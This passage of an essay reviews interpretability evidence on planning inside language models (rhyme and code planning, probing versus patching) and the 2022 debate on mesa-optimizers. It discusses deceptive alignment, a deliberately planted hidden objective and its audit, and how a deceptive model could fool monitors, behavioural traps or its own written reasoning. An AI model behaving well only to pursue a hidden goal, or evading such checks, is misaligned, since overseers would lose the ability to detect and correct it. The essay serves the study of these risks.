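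The two Sokoban studies also bear on d. The network was tiny, its behaviour suggested search, and a team that knew what a plan would look like used probes to look for one, but still missed the competing paths. Language models in 2022 were far larger, and nobody knew what a plan inside one would look like.

### Planned words in language models

Several researchers have tried to read future text from a language model's activations. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct a paragraph from the activations of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 at the break just before it. Their best method did about as well as a model given the paragraph's first five tokens. Outlines of a whole answer were much harder to recover. In the larger Gemma 2 9B, information about the next topic appeared mainly at the paragraph break, so the activations before the break seemed to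 be mostly about the current paragraph. How far ahead information about future text reaches depends on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), this information faded steadily with distance in models trained on an artificial grammar but persisted in a task that requires working backwards from the answer.

A model can have information about its later outputs without planning them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could easily predict its later outputs, although the task needs no planning. They propose two conditions for planning. First, the model must have a representation of a later word that causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning. Second, the same representation must shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later word, which they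 call backward planning. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and this may be why it later writes "Austin". But it would have written "is" next anyway, so the representation doesn't meet the second condition.

The best-known case that does meet both comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, which ended with "had to grab it". At the line break, before it had written the second line, the model had active features for both "rabbit" and "habit". It normally wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote one ending in "a powerful habit" instead.

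The experiment shows that the model represents a future word and that this affects the words before it. It is also partial evidence that the model compares alternatives, because two candidate words are present and the model uses one when the other is removed. But it doesn't show the model working out a line for each word and choosing the better line. The requirement that the word rhyme and make sense comes from the prompt, so the experiment isn't evidence of a persistent objective.

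Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave almost the same couplet to Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller open model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", which rhymes just as well. But no feature for "habit" affected the output until the model was about to write that word, so the researchers concluded that it had improvised.

The same model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires a "1" near the end of the line to pick out that element. A feature for "1" was active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. Of 60 tasks the model could solve, they classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation,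 and left the rest unclassified. In some of the unclassified tasks, suppressing a feature produced only nonsense, which could mean that the intervention had removed a plan or that it had broken the model.

Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model, which had not been tuned to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for two incompatible later tokens, "2" and "-", and wrote a wrong formula with a minus sign. When the researchers suppressed the features for "-", it wrote the correct formula. So planning of this kind can appear before instruction tuning, and a model can hold competing plans. As with Claude's rhymes, the experiment shows that one candidate can displace another but not how the model scores them.

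Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a". The 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of the "an" cases right, and its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five in cases where a model had failed made it much better at choosing "an". Neither change had much effect where the right word was "a", which the models tend to choose anyway.

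Their results for couplets were mostly negative. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a rhyme about 60% of the time. When the researchers used its rhyme features to push it towards a different sound, it used the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. The middle of the line often changed as well, but the changed words didn't prepare for the new rhyme any better than the original ones. Backward planning appeared only in short phrases, such as "in the night".

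Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for a similar effect across three families of models. In the largest model of each family, probes could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break, much as in Claude. To see whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one position with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers:

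| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma 3 27B relied on information at the line break. The other models kept drawing on the word they had to rhyme with, even though a probe could read the rhyme at the line break. Probing alone would therefore have suggested planning in all three model families. In Gemma 3 27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Patching these heads recovered about 90% of the effect of replacing all the line-break activations at the best layer.

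The estimates are rough because they come from five pairs of prompts with 20 samples each, and Ma and Rui measured only whether the last word rhymed. Their result shows that at the line break, Gemma 3 27B stores a constraint on a future word and uses it. It doesn't show that the model has picked a particular word or is weighing several. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Llama model is more than twice as large.

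None of these experiments found a standing objective in a language model. They weren't designed to find one, because each traced a plan for a particular word within a single prompt.

### An objective planted on purpose

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic instead gave a language model a hidden objective and asked other researchers to find out what was wrong with it. They first trained the model on documents that described errors in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these errors. It went on to exploit others that it had only read about, so it had learned something more general than the specific behaviors it was trained to perform.

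Four teams investigated the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to draw out odd behaviour. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

Unlike the studies of rhymes, the study by Marks and colleagues concerns a criterion that carries over from one context to another. This is the best evidence here of something like a standing objective in a language model. The study doesn't show that the model searches for actions that satisfy the criterion. It also doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such an objective, since Marks and colleagues put this one there deliberately.

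The audit is still the closest thing to a measurement of d, because the hidden objective was known to be present. Three successes out of three is encouraging, but the sample is small, and a method that works half the time would do as well in one case out of eight. The teams also knew they were looking for something worrying, and could search for traces of it in training data written to produce it. An objective that emerged from ordinary text would leave no such documents. These results don't apply to 2022, when researchers had neither sparse autoencoders for language models nor a planted objective to practise on.

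### Which models the null result covered

For models the size of GPT-2 small, later research mostly agrees with the null result. Wu and colleagues found little preparation for later tokens in such a model. The smallest Qwen-3 model, which is about five times as large and much more recent, could not plan even one word ahead to choose between "a" and "an". If these models contain a search procedure, it contributes little to the tasks tested so far. However, researchers were looking for planned words and could have missed a search for something else.

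It is less clear whether GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues traced facts, did any planning. With 1.5 billion parameters, it is not much smaller than Gemma 2 2B, which plans in some programming tasks. Google trained Gemma on far more text and code, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-2 XL planned. But a study of factual recall like the one by Meng and colleagues would have missed Gemma's planning too.

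The largest language models of 2022 were a hundred times the size of GPT-2 XL. None of the interventions described here used GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, or any model near its size. The largest model that Olsson and colleagues examined was less than a tenth the size of GPT-3, and they were studying copying. For GPT-3, d was therefore close to zero, and the formula implies that interpretability research in 2022 left the odds that it contained an internal search unchanged.

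## How each side of the agency debate read the evidence

In 2022, interpretability research did not give grounds for a firm view on whether large language models contain hidden optimizers, so people who held one needed other grounds. Some argued from how much computation search requires, some from the kinds of solution that training tends to produce, and some from what language models write. Few of them discussed specific interpretability studies.

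*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a similar gap in the wider literature on misaligned AI. According to the paper, most of this literature relied on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, while the work that focused on deep learning was very informal and engaged little with deep learning research.

Scott Alexander wrote the well-known blog post *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* in April 2022 to popularize the idea of a mesa-optimizer. He says that no full mesa-optimizers exist as far as anyone knows, but that nobody would know if training had produced one, because most AIs are black boxes to their programmers. He could therefore infer very little from the lack of known cases. He argues that gradient descent should eventually find planning agents, because people benefit from considering their actions and choosing the best one, and this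 seems to help in a broad class of situations. By then Elhage and colleagues had described induction heads, and Meng and colleagues had released the first version of their study of stored facts. Alexander mentions neither, and his argument doesn't depend on them.

### From simple mechanisms to the whole network

One argument against hidden optimizers is based on the mechanisms researchers found in language models: attention heads that copy earlier text, layers that look up facts, and a circuit that picks the name that occurs only once. None of these mechanisms compares plans. If the rest of the network consists of similar parts, the network probably contains no optimizer.

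This argument also assumes that the explained behaviours are a fair sample of what the network does. They weren't, because researchers tended to pick behaviours with a short, predictable answer that they could score automatically, and planning would help a model little on such tasks. The argument further assumes that an optimizer would need complicated parts. The regression networks are a counterexample, since a linear attention layer is no more complicated than a copying head, yet several in a row can improve a fitted rule step by step.

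Olsson and colleagues came closest to treating induction heads as evidence against hidden optimizers, writing that they had not observed any evidence of mesa-optimizers. But they limited their claim about the main mechanism of in-context learning to small models, and they did not conclude that large models contain no optimizer. Those who doubted that large models would contain one, such as Ivan Vendrov, mostly argued that search is a poor use of a network's limited computation, an argument that does not depend on induction heads.

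Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board is strong evidence against the claim that language models learn only surface statistics. Someone who doubts that these models contain hidden optimizers can still accept that evidence, because a network can have a detailed world model without having aims.

### Using a predictor as a microscope

If a predictor has knowledge but no aims, people might be able to use its knowledge without building an agent. Chris Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI in 2019 and later worked on the induction-head research at Anthropic, had a proposal of this kind. Evan Hubinger, first author of the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers, described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019). Hubinger wrote the post after much discussion with Olah, but warned that it was his own interpretation of Olah's views.

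In the proposal, called microscope AI, developers train a model to predict a large body of data, and researchers use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People then use that knowledge to decide what to do, so the model itself never acts on the world. Olah contrasted this with an oracle, a system people use for its answers. Google Translate is like an oracle because people use its translations. The microscope version would be an interface to the linguistic knowledge inside the model.

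Microscope AI would require far more understanding than anyone had. Olah thought that researchers could in principle turn a whole network into code that people can read, even if the code were as long as the Linux kernel (the core of a large operating system). He also expected networks to get easier to interpret as they improved, up to about human level, because weaker networks lack the capacity for the right concepts and use confused ones instead. For example, InceptionV1 is easier to interpret than AlexNet, an older and weaker network. Beyond human level, he guessed, networks' concepts would remain clear but become alien to people.

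Both of those networks classify images, so the comparison is weak evidence about language models and no evidence about goals. The 2019 post also suggests that researchers could succeed by inspecting every neuron. *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah co-wrote in 2022, explains that this would not be enough because one neuron can help represent several unrelated features. Olah didn't claim the work was nearly done. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he compared the situation to an alien organism landing on Earth with remarkable abilities that everybody would rush to explain.

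Olah generally agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents, and he ranked them last of four ways for interpretability to make AI safer. He ranked auditing (checking a model for problems before releasing it) first. His team practised with an "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and another has to work out what changed. The altered network might, for example, label pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. In 2025, Anthropic ran a much larger version of this game by planting a hidden objective in a language model.

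Hubinger pointed out a more basic problem with microscope AI in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Training a predictor might produce a mesa-optimizer anyway, especially if the data includes human writing. The safety of microscope AI partly depends on predictors having no aims, so it can't be used to argue that they have none. Researchers could use interpretability tools to check whether a predictor has aims, but Olah's case for auditing assumes that the model isn't actively trying to deceive those tools.

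### Too little understood to draw a conclusion

In 2021, Filan asked Hubinger how often the networks that people train are mesa-optimizers, and Hubinger answered, "I have no idea." He guessed that most networks of the time were not, but his definition depends on what a system does internally, and researchers couldn't look inside well enough to apply it. He called the field's understanding of how networks break down into parts "still pretty minimal", even after Olah's work on circuits.

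Hubinger nevertheless thought that a language model might well search. Language has few strict rules, so a model could benefit from generating several possible continuations and evaluating them. People do something like this when they look for the right word, and a model that imitates the process behind human writing might do the same. He considered search less likely in a language model than in a system trained by reward, but not unlikely. He was giving a reason to expect search and did not claim that anyone had observed it.

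In August 2022 he made a stronger argument about a particular kind of optimizer in a talk that he published as *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned model has a goal of its own and behaves well in training only because this helps it to pursue that goal later. Hubinger argued that training favours such models by default. Part of his case is about simplicity. Suppose that a model consists of a world model, an optimization procedure and an objective, which take W, P and G bits to describe. Its total length is then

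W + P + G.

Any model that performs well on a demanding task needs a good world model and a good optimization procedure, so W and P are about the same whatever its goal, and only G differs. A model that directly shares its developers' goal needs a full description of that goal in its weights, so G grows as the goal gets more complicated. A model whose goal is to find out what the developers want and do it needs only a reliable pointer to their wishes, but that pointer can be complicated too. A deceptive model can have any simple long-term goal. G doesn't have to include anything about the developers' goal, because the model works out for itself that it should behave well for now.

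Hubinger acknowledged that deceptive models are at a speed disadvantage, because they need extra reasoning to get from their own goal to good behaviour. He also said he doesn't necessarily expect real models to divide neatly into these three parts.

A more serious limitation is that P appears in every sum, so the calculation compares optimizers with different goals but does not show that training produces an optimizer. If a network is a bundle of heuristics with no general optimization procedure, the comparison doesn't apply to it. Interpretability evidence could therefore have a large effect on the argument, but the talk contains very little of it. Hubinger's evidence is mostly about training. For example, he cites networks that perform poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time before they settle on an exact algorithm, which suggests that training reaches the same simple solution regardless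 of how it starts.

The main exception is a study of a network trained to play a simple video game about collecting a gold coin. Researchers had found a coin detector in the network that was connected to its choice of actions. Hubinger takes this as a sign that networks learn proxies, things that correlate with what their developers want. This is the clearest case in the talk of treating an interpretability result as evidence for a component of agency. However, the network learned from rewards, and a detector that influences actions could just as easily be part of a reflex.

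Hubinger, one of the leading proponents of the idea of hidden optimizers, was much less worried about GPT-3 than the talk's title might suggest, and he did not claim that the language models of 2022 were scheming. "What is GPT-3 actually doing? Who knows?" he said, but he thought it looked as if it was just modelling the world, without the awareness of its own situation that deception requires. If he had to bet, he would guess that training on text alone would not make future models deceptive either, because "predict the world" is a simple goal for training to instil. He expected this to change if developers then trained the model to win human approval.

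Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was more pessimistic in his essay *AGI Ruin* (June 2022). He wrote that nobody has any idea what goes on inside the huge arrays of numbers that make up a network, and that pictures of a transformer's attention don't reveal whether it is planning to kill people. He had other reasons for expecting trained systems to have unintended goals, including the example of evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who want many other things.

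### What would count against this position

Anyone who calls the findings uninformative should be able to say what an informative one would look like, and Hubinger partly did. In the 2021 interview, he said that a searching network must have some way to come up with options, store them and narrow them down. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to locate these parts, even if they are spread over many neurons. If researchers fully understood a capable network and found no such parts, this would count against search in that network, but they were far from understanding any capable network that well.

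Hubinger also makes a testable prediction about training in his talk. Networks sometimes get worse at handling new data as they grow, then improve as they grow further. He attributes this to training favouring simpler solutions, and predicts that the dip would disappear if researchers could make simpler solutions available to training before more complicated ones. If the prediction failed, it would weaken his account of what training favours and the argument about deception that depends on it.

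Hubinger suggested a behavioural test that gives models a fake opportunity to misbehave. He expected it to expose some early deceptive models, but to stop working once models could recognize the trap. A model that misbehaved would therefore be evidence for his view, but good behaviour from a capable model would be only weak evidence against it. This asymmetry doesn't make the hypothesis false, since it follows from the idea that a good deceiver is hard to catch. But it does make evidence from inside the network more important.

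Yudkowsky's position is even harder to test with interpretability tools. He argued in the same essay that training a model against a detector of bad thoughts partly selects for thoughts the detector misses. The point is sound, but it applies only to models trained this way. Nobody had trained the models that Olsson's and Meng's groups studied to hide anything, so his argument is no reason to distrust their results. A better reason not to read much into those results is that neither group was looking for plans.

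### Agents in the text

Some researchers thought the place to look for agency was the text a model writes over many forward passes, rather than a single pass. In a long output, a model can list options, weigh them and settle on one, even if no single pass does any of this.

The best-known statement of a view like this is *Simulators* (September 2022) by janus, who also co-wrote *Searching for Search*. The essay describes GPT as a simulator that simulates the characters in its text. In this account, a character can have goals and make plans, but the model that produces it does not share those goals. When the prompt changes, the same model produces a different character with different goals.

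Janus argued mainly from the training objective, which rewards accurate prediction whatever the characters want, and from GPT-3's output, not from probes or circuits. Two months later, *Searching for Search* addressed how to detect search inside the network, so janus evidently did not think the simulator view had settled that question.

Jacob Andreas of MIT uses evidence from inside networks in *Language Models as Agent Models* (December 2022). He argues that a language model can infer from a text what the text's author probably believes and wants, and that this representation of the author shapes what the model writes next. One of his examples is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character of product reviews. A single unit in it tracked whether the review was positive or negative, and fixing the unit's value changed the tone of the reviews that the network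 wrote. Another example is his earlier research with Belinda Li and Maxwell Nye, in which they used a language model's activations to decode the state of the situation that a text described.

These results support answering yes to the first two of the four questions, because the information is present and affects the output. They don't show that the model compares alternatives. The goal is that of the apparent author, so it changes with the prompt. Andreas's model of an author is therefore like the chess program whose user types in a new criterion before each game, rather than an engine that always tries to win.

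Andreas and janus disagree with the surface-statistics view as much as Hubinger does, since predicting what a particular character would do next takes more than a list of word correlations. But their view doesn't rule out something worse in the network than its characters. In the discussion after Hubinger's 2022 talk, someone suggested reading a model's written reasoning as a simple transparency tool. Hubinger objected that a deceptive model can write whatever will convince its overseers, and that "each individual forward pass could still be deceptive".

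Later work also suggests that researchers have to study both the forward pass and the text. Claude 3.5 Haiku had features for a rhyming word before it had written any of the line leading up to it, so at least some planning does not show in the text until later. This finding does not show that the model was being deceptive.

### Wentworth and Shah on retargeting a search

The most detailed exchange about what interpretability might find began with a proposal by John Wentworth, *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Wentworth noticed that many plans for making AI safe become much easier if one assumes excellent interpretability tools. He suggested using such tools directly, in three steps:

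1. Find the model's internal concept for something its developers would want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
2. Find the model's internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it aims at that concept.

Wentworth's method assumes that the model has a suitable concept and that it contains a search process that can accept different targets. If both hold, developers can set the model's objective themselves instead of relying on training to produce the right one, though they still have to choose a good objective. Wentworth didn't think the method was robust enough for a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be catastrophic. He also expected developers would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a badly aimed search became dangerous.

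Wentworth suggested that a system without such a search might not be very dangerous, if dangerous intelligence requires a search that can change targets. This is a big assumption. A system with a fixed goal and many specialized heuristics could also do a lot of harm, and there would be no single place to change its goal.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied in the comments. Shah was already fairly optimistic about AI before the studies of language-model circuits. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, he gave an extremely rough 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimizing against humans, even without further efforts by people focused on the long-term future. He agreed that Wentworth's proposal was an interesting baseline, but preferred more complicated schemes because they don't require the model to contain a search whose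 target can be changed. He thought the systems that matter probably wouldn't contain one. The more complicated schemes also remain useful when interpretability tools are poor. In a debate between two AIs, for example, one could point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens, even if nobody can find the opponent's search process.

Evan R. Murphy, another commenter, asked Shah why he doubted that such systems would be mesa-optimizers, and Shah gave two further reasons. First, he considered internal search a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so he started from a low probability, and the arguments for search seemed too weak to raise it much. Second, he argued that search is inefficient. A model that can perform only 10^15 calculations can't consider 10^100 plans. It might compare ten plans, or even a million, but then how it came up with those plans matters most.

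Picking one plan out of 10^100 takes about 332 bits of optimization, and choosing the best of a million candidates accounts for only about 20 of those bits. Changing the criterion for that final choice would therefore leave most of the optimization unchanged.

Wentworth objected that Shah seemed to equate search with trying out plans one by one, which A* avoids by using heuristics. Shah answered that the heuristics in A* are very specific to the goal, so changing the goal would require changing them too. Wentworth thought the heuristics depend largely on the environment instead, as straight-line distance does in a maze.

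Shah then realized that he and Wentworth might have different systems in mind. Wentworth roughly meant a model that sets itself subgoals and calls a search procedure to achieve each one. Shah had been thinking of a model that is, as a whole, a search aimed at a single goal. He wouldn't have called the first kind a mesa-optimizer, because he didn't see what its overall objective would be. He asked whether Wentworth wanted to cut out the part that chooses the subgoals. Wentworth replied that a good search procedure calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that developers would change only the target of the outermost call.

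Shah doubted that anyone could retarget an adult human's search, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it would basically work, since people can take on quite arbitrary tasks. His example was an acquaintance whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad before Christmas. But he added that most people act on habit most of the time, so someone with a single fixed target would be very unlike a normal human.

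Another commenter illustrated Shah's worry about heuristics with the chess engine Stockfish, which combines search with specialized knowledge about winning. If the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, the search procedure would still work, but Stockfish's rules for judging positions and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. Others replied that an AI with general abilities must have methods that work for many goals, or it wouldn't be general.

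Neither Shah nor Wentworth appealed to induction heads, stored facts or any other mechanism found in language models. FAR.AI's later studies of a network that plays Sokoban, a small test case, partly support Shah. The network's preference for short routes doesn't come from a separate score, so changing the scores alone would not fully change what it aims for. But the network played only one game, and Wentworth's argument was about systems that have to solve many kinds of problem.

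### What changed people's minds

By the end of the exchange, Shah said a trained system could plausibly have Wentworth's design, and he saw no very strong reason why retargeting would fail on it. He said he hadn't been thinking about recursive search procedures. He still expected real systems to be more specialized and to rely less on search. Vendrov had also moved towards expecting some search after reading Wentworth's argument about general heuristics. Both changed their views in response to arguments rather than experiments.

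*Clarifying mesa-optimization* says that one of its authors would change their view if an experiment showed that a network had learned the exact method for solving the knapsack problem. This was unusually specific for the debate.

The clearest effect of an interpretability result was a setback for the third step of Wentworth's research plan in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. A December 2022 LessWrong post on ROME, which links to that plan, found that edits were unreliable even for facts. This finding left open whether language models contain a search process to retarget.
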